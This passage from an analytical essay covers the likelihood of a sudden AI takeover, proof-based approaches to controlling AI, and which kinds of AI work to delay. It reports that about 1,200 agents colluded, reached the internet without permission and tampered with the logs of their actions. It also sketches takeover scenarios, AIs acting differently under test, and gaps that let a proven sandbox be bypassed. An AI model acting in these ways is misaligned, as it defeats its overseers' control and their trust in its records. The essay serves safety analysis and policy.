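For the main question, participants estimated the chance that effective compute (computing power and better algorithms combined) would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. That would be three times the earlier pace. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

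Participants then estimated the chance of a speed-up supposing that AI had outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5%, so the two groups nearly agreed.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR also asked about extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID, or world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. The two groups still disagreed widely when they supposed that AI progress had sped up tenfold, so proof of such a speed-up would not have resolved their disagreement.

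METR calls the results only suggestive, because there were few participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic has doubled. That estimate covers one company and uses a different measure, so it doesn't settle the question, but a threefold acceleration by 2029 looks less remote now than when the participants answered.

### A warning from 22 researchers

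On 28 September 2026, Chan and colleagues published the paper in which they calculated how quickly full automation could speed up AI progress. Its 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

Part of their evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported that AI completed 26% of the company's research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. They also cite research in which AI sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work. However, GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days. Extending recent trends, they tentatively suggest that by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects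 that last months.

Chan and colleagues also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate uses all the compute OpenAI has for running models, leaving none for customers, and Trammell's argument about parallel work suggests that so many researchers could not all be useful at once.

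Their calculation of a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half of full automation starts from the current rate, at which better software doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and nine doublings are enough for a tenfold speed-up. The total time in months is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17

The 76% comes from averaging estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in Jones's model. This λ is surprisingly high because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated effort should keep the gain below twofold. If λ is 1 and the return on research stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which is still extremely fast. The result therefore depends much more on whether AI can do all the research, and whether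 anything else holds it back, than on correcting λ.

Chan and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Past estimates of the return on research may be too high because they come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips. The estimates may also be too low because most leave out improvements made after a model's main training. The supply of text from the internet may grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028. Nobody has direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow an intelligence explosion.

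The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advice from more than 100 experts, says AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

Chan and colleagues make three main recommendations to governments:

- **Find out what is happening inside AI companies.** Companies could have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is progressing, and how they divide spending between people and compute. Independent auditors could work inside them.
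- **Prepare ways to control the pace.** These include safety conditions for further development, limits on how fast capabilities may grow, the option to pause particular research jobs in data centres, and isolated networks for risky work. Countries should also develop ways to verify international agreements.
- **Prepare society for the effects.** Governments need emergency plans, defences against misuse, and safeguards that keep their own use of AI within the law.

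They want these preparations made in advance because an explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking. They do not call for an immediate halt, and they warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favoured.

### No sustained self-improvement by late 2025

In November 2025, El Louadi looked for signs of an intelligence explosion and found no AI system that had kept improving itself without people. He wrote that the gains in every experiment were modest and levelled off after one or two cycles, and that every major advance in model design had come from human researchers.

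El Louadi's phrase "one or two cycles" was already too strong, since the Darwin Gödel Machine had raised its scores over a run of 80 rounds. But people supplied its model and tests, so it was not autonomous in El Louadi's sense. In a 2026 survey, Wen also found no study that had established reliably accelerating self-improvement. El Louadi's main claim therefore still holds for published experiments, though he wrote before companies reported how much of their own research AI now does.

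He also argues that returns are diminishing. By his figures, annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over much of the same period, the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. This is weak evidence, because scores can't exceed 100% and gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

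El Louadi concludes that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future. But machines became useful at AI research only recently, so the earlier decades provide little evidence about what happens next.

### How well forecasters did on 2025

Forecasters predicted AI progress in 2025 fairly well. Epoch AI found that the forecasters' median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasters expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, and AI reached 72.6%. They were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking test, where they expected 62% and the best system scored 82%.

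The forecasters underestimated AI progress on both computer tasks and hacking. These results weaken the claim that an intelligence explosion is unlikely only if that claim assumes slow AI progress, and even then only slightly, because they cover one year and a few tests.

They are even weaker evidence about a takeover by one system. People who underestimate AI as a whole may still be right that no single company will get far ahead, because a leading company's rivals may beat expectations too.

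In the made-up calculation with five claims, each claim had a probability of 60%, which gave the whole scenario a probability of about 8%. If faster progress than expected raised the first two claims, about faster research and the time to react, to 90% each, the total would be about 17%. The scenario would still be unlikely, but more than twice as likely as before.

### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Christiano, who had argued against Yudkowsky that AI progress would be gradual, opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover in *Driverless*: AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. This definition includes takeovers by many systems acting together and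 takeovers that happen gradually.

In an interview with Patel (2026), Paul Christiano put the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down.

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes higher figures from the lectures. Christiano compared the risk to "a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He also gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that, within a year, misaligned AI would leave a person dead, enslaved or unable to live normally because of collateral damage. The coin flip assumes no caution and the 20% includes harm short of a takeover, so the two figures are not directly comparable. They are also rough personal judgements, so the difference between 10% and 20% means little.

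Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September but says he speaks as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results AI had produced in about a month, and to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Both are evidence that progress is fast, not that one system will pull ahead. He is also very unsure about timing, and wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

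### The forecasts closest to a sudden takeover

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario from the interview that comes close to a sudden takeover by a single system. A swarm of AI agents inside a company takes control of it and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure of the internet and overthrow the US government, plausibly within six to twelve months. If the copies shared one aim, they would count as a single system here. Christiano's probability for this scenario over the next year is at most his rough 10%, since that figure covers takeovers of every kind.

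A smaller event shows that agents within one project can act together against instructions. Chan and colleagues describe the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents. OpenAI had assigned them hacking tests to complete separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. They did not try to seize control of OpenAI, which would have required far more planning and persistence.

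Others have considered whether a lead could become decisive but have not given a probability. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one, although the spread of technology could preserve some balance. In the 2025 interviews, a former researcher at a leading AI company feared that whoever automated AI research first would control the future of AI permanently. Of the 20 participants with a clear view on whether companies would release AI capable of such research, half expected companies to keep it internal, which would make it easier for one company to keep its gains to itself.

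Hanson's 2023 estimate of much less than 1% is still the one that most directly concerns a sudden takeover by a single system. He made it before AI did much of the work at AI companies, and it depends on his view that large, broad advances rarely stay secret. Faster research weakens that view only if it also helps a company keep its advances to itself or use them before rivals catch up.

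## Proposals to prove control before building

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by testing it, watching it fail and repairing it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Society survived the collapses and learned from them. If the first AI able to take over the world did so suddenly, nobody would be able to build a better second one. Some researchers therefore want mathematical proof, before anyone builds an AI or switches it on, that it will stay under control.

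Safeguards have to be far more reliable when a failure can't be undone. Suppose that each new AI system has a 1% chance of escaping control. That rate may be tolerable if people can repair the damage. But if a single escape is permanent, developers who launch 50 such systems run an almost 40% risk of losing control for good.

Testing can't easily establish very low failure rates. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that travels a million miles without trouble, which suggests that it fails less than once per million miles. But a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure, and ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles. The result also holds only while conditions stay the same. A self-improving AI changes the system that people tested,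 and an AI that recognises a test may behave better during it.

Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took this reasoning furthest in the Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Hunt expected AI to become superintelligent "essentially overnight" and then exploit any gap in its safeguards, so he rejected any safeguard that wasn't certain to work. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told him that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that what counts as "good enough" depends on how the technology develops. Leike's answer is more convincing if AI improves over years, because people can then raise the standard as they learn.

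### A machine that waits for a proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps changes that do well in tests, is named after a stricter design. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that starts with one program for acting in the world and another that searches for proofs. It also starts with axioms, or statements assumed to be true, about its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function. The utility function is the score the machine is built to maximise, such as its expected total reward over the rest of its life.

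The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now would bring more utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds such a pair, the machine switches, and the new program may replace any of the code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better program later. If switching now would bring a utility of 100 and waiting for a better program would bring 110, even after accounting for the delay, the machine has to wait.

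The proof must also account for everything the new program might later change. This is Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that a harmless first change could lead to a destructive second one. The machine also can't adopt an easier utility function unless it proves that doing so scores well under the present one.

The drawback is that the machine ignores every improvement it can't prove useful. Schmidhuber acknowledges that in some environments it would never prove anything useful enough to act on. He also leaves open which theorems a practical machine should start with so that it doesn't have to prove them itself.

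The design protects the utility function, whatever it is. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward goes up by 3 whenever a certain input reads "11". A machine with that rule could gain by seizing control of whatever sends the input, and would do so once it had proved that this would increase its reward. Its proofs would guarantee that it got better at collecting reward, even in ways its builders didn't intend.

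### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and his colleagues hoped to prove that an AI with good goals would keep them as it improved itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents, so that the same goals repeat from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor. They ran into a problem they named the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

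*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains the obstacle with a simple agent. A clever but untrusted component suggests an action and supplies a proof that the action is at least as good as a safe default, such as doing nothing. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof is faulty. The component might also suggest replacing the agent with a cleverer one that checks proofs by the same rules, called T.

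1. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove in T that the successor's actions will be at least as good as the default.
2. It can't examine those actions one by one, because a cleverer successor will think of things the agent can't foresee.
3. It does know that the successor will depart from the default only when T proves that an action is good enough. So it needs a general principle: if T proves that an action is good enough, then it is.
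4. Löb's theorem says that if T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true", then T can already prove X.
5. So T can prove the general principle only if it also proves that every action is good enough, including terrible ones.
6. If T is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the agent therefore can't approve the successor in this way, even though the successor would follow the same rules as the agent itself.

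*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system T can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". Adding an axiom that everything T proves is true doesn't help, because the axiom would cover every statement, including 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem T would then prove 0 = 1.

Too much trust in a successor also leads to bad decisions. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants someone to press a button, but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button.

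One way round the obstacle uses a stack of proof systems. T0 is ordinary mathematics, T1 adds the assumption that T0 is trustworthy, T2 adds the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, but after seven rewrites it reaches T0 and can't justify another this way. Seven rewrites last three and a half years if each generation takes six months, or a week if each takes a day. Fallenstein and Soares also describe an endless sequence of systems in which each can show that the next is reliable for a limited class of statements, such as whether the AI will avoid destroying the world up to any given time.

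*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle facing Yudkowsky's agents also makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent, and proposes two logics that avoid it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that reason with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. They sketch proofs that, under certain conditions, such agents would not want to modify themselves. One proof in effect assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable", and they say the theorems are still a long way from giving practical advice.

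The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent from proving that its own rules are sound, but an outsider with stronger rules can still prove it. People at an AI company could in principle be that outsider. The obstacle is therefore most serious for the program in Yudkowsky's 2008 story, which rewrites itself without anyone else involved. Even a complete solution would only preserve the goals an AI already had.

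*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a small working system that can change its own rules while an outside checker checks each change. The system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Each change needs a proof, accepted by the proof-checking program Lean, that it adds new behaviour without altering what existing programs do. The interpreter accepted a rule that turns a number into an instruction to multiply, so that "2 3 4" gives 24 while 1 + 2 is still 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result.

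A language model can propose the changes and write the proofs, and people need to trust only the small checker. Amin's system requires much less than Schmidhuber's, because a change only has to be harmless, not the best one available. "Harmless" can be defined exactly for an interpreter, but nobody has found an equally exact definition for an AI that acts in the world.

### Chips that refuse unproven code

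In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose that powerful programs carry a proof that they meet a set of safety rules, and that chips run only programs that have one. DNA synthesis machines, drones and chip factories would require proofs too. The design software, the data centre, the synthesis machine and the drones would then each block a terrorist who tried to use AI to release a virus.

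The proposal relies on proofs that can be extremely hard to find but easy to check. Metamath, a system for writing formal proofs, has a checker only 300 lines long. A small checker like this can verify a proof from an AI that nobody understands or trusts. If the axioms are true and the checker works, the AI can't produce a valid proof of something false, however intelligent it is.

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering useful methods, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. They want people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI. They expect that the deployed programs generally won't be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the methods, and other tools would turn those methods into ordinary code. They admit that an AI may need to be as capable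 as a human before it can express everything it knows as code, and that by then it may be too late.

They also argue that only proof can guarantee control. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AI may find that way.

If an exact model of a finite computer is safe, a proof of its safety exists, since a complete check of every state would itself be a proof. But the proof might be too long for anyone to find. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A system could therefore be safe even though nobody could ever prove it. The argument gives good reason to distrust a system without a proof, but the lack of a known proof doesn't show that the system has a flaw.

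### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro later joined 15 other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, in setting out the broader approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- **The world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what people are unsure about.
- **The safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **The verifier** produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification, provided that the world model is right.

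For a self-driving car, the world model would cover roads, weather and other drivers, and the specification would be a ranked set of rules. The guarantee could be a proof that the car never breaks a rule, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no numerical guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing is at level 1 or 2, and they consider only levels 8 to 10 strong.

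The verifier can check the AI's outputs without anyone knowing how the AI produced them. Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the AI while it runs. If events contradicted the world model, a simpler backup would take over and bring the system to a safe state. The backup needs to be trustworthy as well, because switching the controller off isn't always safe, as with a car on a motorway.

### Proving that a program stays offline

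Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that probability. It describes formal proof as feasible now for short programs and simple properties, and perhaps later for wrappers, the programs through which an AI acts on other systems.

Suppose an AI can act only through a simple wrapper that accepts requests to read or write files in one folder and returns an error for anything else. The developers want to prove that the wrapper never opens a network connection.

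Their specification is that, for every possible sequence of requests, the wrapper never asks the operating system to open a connection. Their world model describes what each instruction in the programming language does, and what the operating system does when the wrapper calls it. The proof then has three steps:

1. Before the first request, the wrapper has opened no connection.
2. Suppose it has opened none after *n* requests. The next request is a valid read, a valid write or something else. The code for each case calls only functions that handle files or return a message, and none of these opens a connection. So the wrapper has opened none after *n* + 1 requests.
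3. It follows that the wrapper has opened none after any number of requests.

The developers also have to prove that no request can overwrite the wrapper's code, for example with a file name too long for the memory set aside for it. Some programming languages rule this out automatically. Unlike tests, which cover only the requests that somebody tried, the finished proof covers every request that a superintelligent AI could invent.

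It still leaves a good deal uncovered:

- **Other programs.** A backup program may copy everything in the folder to a server. The AI's files then reach the internet although the wrapper has opened no connection.
- **Existing connections.** The program that starts the wrapper may pass it a connection that is already open. The specification rules out opening one, but says nothing about using one.
- **The operating system.** A bug may make a file function do something that the world model leaves out.
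- **Hardware.** If Anyone Builds It's *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the "rowhammer" attack. A program rapidly changes the memory cells on either side of a protected cell, and the electrical disturbance changes the protected cell too.
- **People.** An engineer may copy a file to another computer, or run the AI without the wrapper. When Claude models broke into real systems during tests, they had internet access because of a configuration mistake, which a proof about a wrapper's code would not have prevented.

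The developers could widen the specification to "nothing the AI writes ever leaves this computer". They would then have to model the hardware, the staff and every other program on the computer. This stronger guarantee would depend on a much larger world model, which could be wrong in more places.

### Specifications, world models and people

For a general AI, the specification is probably the hardest part. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute may work in ordinary situations but fail once a powerful AI starts optimising for it. For example, if the rule were "no user goes to hospital within a week of following the advice", the chatbot could satisfy it by persuading sick people to stay at home.

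Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI can help write and criticise specifications. They also point out that some useful specifications are short. A DNA synthesis machine could come with a proof that it won't make certain pathogens, and a computer with a proof that it won't accept a login without the right credentials. Such proofs would make some attacks harder, but they wouldn't show that the AI itself was under control.

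Errors in the world model add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over *n* steps gives real-world safety with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000, so they suggest running an AI for a limited time and then verifying it again. A good record of predictions isn't enough to establish a small ε. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that a world model's accuracy alone doesn't show it is safe to rely on, because errors can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that learn from experience in a form that people can check formally, with a measurable error.

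*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more basic doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues answer that present theories are reliable in familiar conditions, and that the specification can forbid the AI from leaving those conditions. Human behaviour is harder to model than physics, so they suggest proving safety for a whole range of possible behaviour instead of predicting what each person will do. Widening that range reduces the number of useful actions the AI can prove safe.

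They also argue that if an AI can plan a takeover reliably, accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs to understand only one route that works, while a proof of safety has to rule out every route. So an AI could know enough to take over even if nobody, including the AI, knew enough to prove a takeover impossible.

A different objection comes from the theory of computation. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends this to self-modification in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, and proves that no general method can determine whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change.

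But developers don't need a method that works for every program, because they can refuse any program or change that they fail to prove safe, as Amin's interpreter does. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that people can verify one fixed system. The theorem does mean developers will sometimes refuse safe changes. In a race, a developer that refuses them may fall behind one that doesn't.

Rivals are also a problem for this approach, because a proof restrains only the systems people apply it to. Tegmark and Omohundro want a worldwide standard under which all powerful chips check proofs, and sensors that erase a device's secret keys if anyone tampers with it. That would take agreement among governments and chipmakers. Until the standard existed, research on building a controllable AI could also teach others how to build an uncontrolled one, which would probably be easier.

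Even people who consider disaster nearly certain can reject proof of safety as the standard. Yudkowsky and Soares both worked on the mathematics of self-improving AI, but they do not demand provably safe AI. The page for their book, If Anyone Builds It, says such a proof is probably impossible even in principle and, if possible, probably not worth the effort. They accept justified risks. They want to stop because they think superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone by default, and they compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where nobody would be discussing faulty seatbelts.

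### Why cheaper proofs are not enough

Until recently, the work of writing proofs was itself a large obstacle. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that people had needed "gargantuan effort" to verify an entire operating system, and that AI could not yet do such work by itself. The best system they cited had proved 82.6% of a collection of Metamath theorems. They expected AI to become good enough for verification work soon.

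AI has since become much better at finding proofs, as the settling of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 showed. Amin argues that proof checkers are becoming practical for large systems, and that language models can now write proofs for them to check.

Both developments make the proving step of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan more realistic. Proofs about software differ from proofs in mathematics, but AI that is good at one could probably help with the other. It could then verify programs that nobody has had time to verify. A proof checker could also catch mistakes that human reviewers miss.

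Writing the specification has not become easier to the same degree. Mathematicians usually have an exact statement to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians agree on what this means, and its truth doesn't depend on hardware or human behaviour. There is no comparable statement of "this AI will never take control from people".

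Proofs that are easy to produce can even make a poor specification more dangerous, because they make it seem more trustworthy. If agents write both the specification and the proof, they may choose a specification that is easy to satisfy, a form of reward hacking. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. For the same reason, people need to understand and approve the specification themselves, which takes time no matter how quickly AI can write proofs.

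### A precondition or one safeguard among several

If a sudden takeover is likely, it makes sense to require proof of control before building a very powerful AI. Other safeguards would have to work the first time against a system far more capable than any tested before. Using several safeguards might help less than it seems. If three safeguards each missed one failure in ten and were independent, together they would miss only one in a thousand, but an AI clever enough to defeat one may be able to defeat all three.

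Nobody can yet write an adequate specification or world model for a general AI, so requiring a full proof of control before building one would in practice forbid building it for now. A ban until developers show that their systems are safe would have the same effect.

If a sudden takeover is unlikely, people have more chances to find and correct failures, and proof can be one safeguard among several. Developers could then use proofs where the specification is short, for example to show that a wrapper stays offline or that an off switch works, and rely on testing, monitoring and human review for the rest. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend a "portfolio" that includes methods that need fewer resources, such as testing, because nobody knows how soon dangerous systems will arrive.

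## How the probability changes what to delay

Most people who want to slow AI down want to slow some kinds of work more than others. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses "slowing down AI" to mean three things: reducing the pace of AI progress in general, moving people and money from riskier work to safer work, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong reason to think they are safe. Requiring developers to prove they can control an AI before they build it would be a strict form of halting.

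Which AI work to delay depends on where the danger comes from. In a sudden takeover it comes from a single project, in the fast and shared scenario from several racing developers, and in the slow scenario from the places where people use AI.

### Seven things to delay

The table gives the likely effect of each delay, assuming that it applies to every developer.

| What to delay | Sudden takeover | Fast and shared | Slow and spread out |
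|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Leaves less hardware for a runaway system, but only after some years | Slows every developer | Makes AI more expensive to use, so people adopt it more slowly |
| Very large training runs | Helps if the dangerous system needs a record run | Slows the leaders and lets others catch up | Little effect, since existing models can already do many jobs |
| Automated AI research | Weakens the feedback loop itself | Gives people more time between generations | Little effect |
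| Research on algorithms | Makes a sudden breakthrough less likely | Slows everyone, because ideas spread | Little effect |
| Autonomous agents | Little effect on a system that acts from inside a laboratory | Gives AI systems fewer chances to act together | Keeps people in the habit of deciding |
| Release of model weights | Little direct effect, and may lengthen the leader's lead | Keeps some developers out of the race | Leaves fewer systems in use that nobody can recall |
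| Use in critical roles | Gives the system less to start from | Makes it easier to shut many systems down | Protects human control directly |

Chips are the easiest of these to track. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* points out that one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch AI chips, and another, TSMC, makes the vast majority of the chips. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group, records the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that people probably shouldn't celebrate advances in hardware. But cutting production wouldn't affect the chips that companies already own, so it would do little to prevent a takeover in the next year or two.

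Limits on large training runs become less effective over time if research on algorithms continues. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the figure Cunningham and colleagues used, a developer can get the same result after three years with a twenty-seventh of the compute. A limit on training therefore has to become stricter over time unless algorithm research slows too. That research is much harder to police because it may need only a few clever people and a modest number of chips.

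AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests that companies should automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would slow progress a great deal if the newest models are far better at research than older ones, but hardly at all if they are only slightly better. People who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid therefore have less reason to object to the rule. Auditors would have to judge whether what a model was doing counted as AI research, which AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do.

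"Autonomous agents" here means agents that act outside the company that built them, because limiting agents inside it would largely mean limiting automated research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik considers a gradual transition more likely than a sudden one, but thinks that even a human-level AI might take over without rapid self-improvement if it could copy itself across the internet. If he is right, limits on autonomous agents also have some value against a takeover.

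Holding back model weights is the hardest case to judge, because a delay would reduce misuse but could also make it easier for one project to get far ahead. People who download a model can usually remove its safeguards, and nobody can take the copies back. But open models also keep the rest of the world within months of the leaders. Anyone who thinks a sudden takeover is likely has a reason to worry about one project getting far ahead, although widespread access to weaker systems might not be much of a defence.

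Delaying AI work helps only if developers use the extra time to learn about safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a model in use, which adds up each month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which Gan assumes depends on how far its abilities rise and not on how fast. If developers learn nothing about safety in the extra time, slower progress leaves the training danger unchanged and adds months of danger from models in use. Gan's scenario takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from AI Futures Project. Without any safety learning, a rule requiring developers to use older models for AI research would raise that chance by 16.8 percentage points, because it adds most of its time late, when the models in use are most dangerous. Under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, the rule's effect ranged from a 12-point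 rise to a 36-point fall.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the inputs in this example are invented to show how the odds of the scenarios can change the choice between two delays.

| | Sudden | Shared | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe with no delay | 80% | 30% | 15% |
| Cut from limiting automated AI research | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Cut from limiting autonomous agents | 2% | 10% | 30% |

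Each cut is a share of the risk. Limiting automated research takes 30% off the 80%, which is 24 percentage points. It takes 9 points off the risk in the shared scenario and 0.75 in the slow one. For someone who gives the three scenarios odds of 50%, 30% and 20%, the saving is

0.5 × 24 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 0.75 ≈ 14.9 points

The same calculation for other odds, and for the limit on agents, gives these results:

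| Odds (sudden / shared / slow) | Total risk with no delay | Saving from limiting research | Saving from limiting agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 52% | 14.9 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 / 45 / 50 | 25% | 5.6 points | 3.7 points |
| 5 / 15 / 80 | 20.5% | 3.2 points | 4.1 points |

Someone who thinks a sudden takeover is as likely as not should clearly limit automated research first. Lowering that estimate from 50% to 5% makes the limit much less valuable, but it still comes out ahead in the second row. It falls behind only in the third row, which also puts a sudden takeover at 5% but changes how likely the fast and shared scenario is compared with the slow one.

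Even if a sudden takeover is unlikely, what to delay still depends on how likely the shared scenario is. If the probability of a sudden takeover is 5%, limiting research is the better choice whenever the probability of the shared scenario is above about 25%. If a sudden takeover is ruled out altogether, that threshold rises to about 38%.

The comparison depends as much on the assumed effects of each limit as on the odds. If limiting automated research cut the risk in the shared scenario by only 10%, because developers raced more slowly but just as recklessly, its risk reduction in the second row would fall from 5.6 points to 2.9, and limiting agents would reduce risk more there too. The example also leaves out the downsides of each limit, and a government could adopt both.

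### When a pause ends in a jump

A delay can change the odds of the scenarios, which the example treats as fixed. The main worry is that a pause builds up an overhang of unused chips or ideas.

Suppose governments stop all large training runs for two years while the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. When the pause ends, developers have 16 times as many chips. If researchers have also improved algorithms threefold each year, each chip achieves nine times as much, so the first new training runs could use up to 144 times the effective compute of the last ones before the pause. Without the pause, developers might have reached the same level in the same two years, but in smaller steps, and people could have learned from each one.

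A jump like this can happen only if chips or ideas keep accumulating, compute is what limits progress, and the restriction ends abruptly. A pause that also stopped chip production and research on algorithms would leave little to catch up on. Lifting the restriction gradually would also help. If governments let the largest permitted training run double every three months, developers would need a year to use the sixteenfold increase in chips.

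History offers few examples of an overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, an externally caused pause, and then a rapid catch-up. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted progress on the record in 1939, while engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very fast for two years without quite returning to the old trend. An online discussion of the search added a possible partial example, the US navy between the world wars.

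AI Impacts offers several explanations for the rarity:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. After a temporary ban on some genetic experiments in the 1970s, scientists returned to work under strict new guidelines.
- Investors and students lose interest in a technology that a government has banned, and may not come back quickly.
- A ban reduces demand for whatever the technology depends on. AI companies buy so many advanced chips that a pause in AI would probably slow the improvement of chips too.

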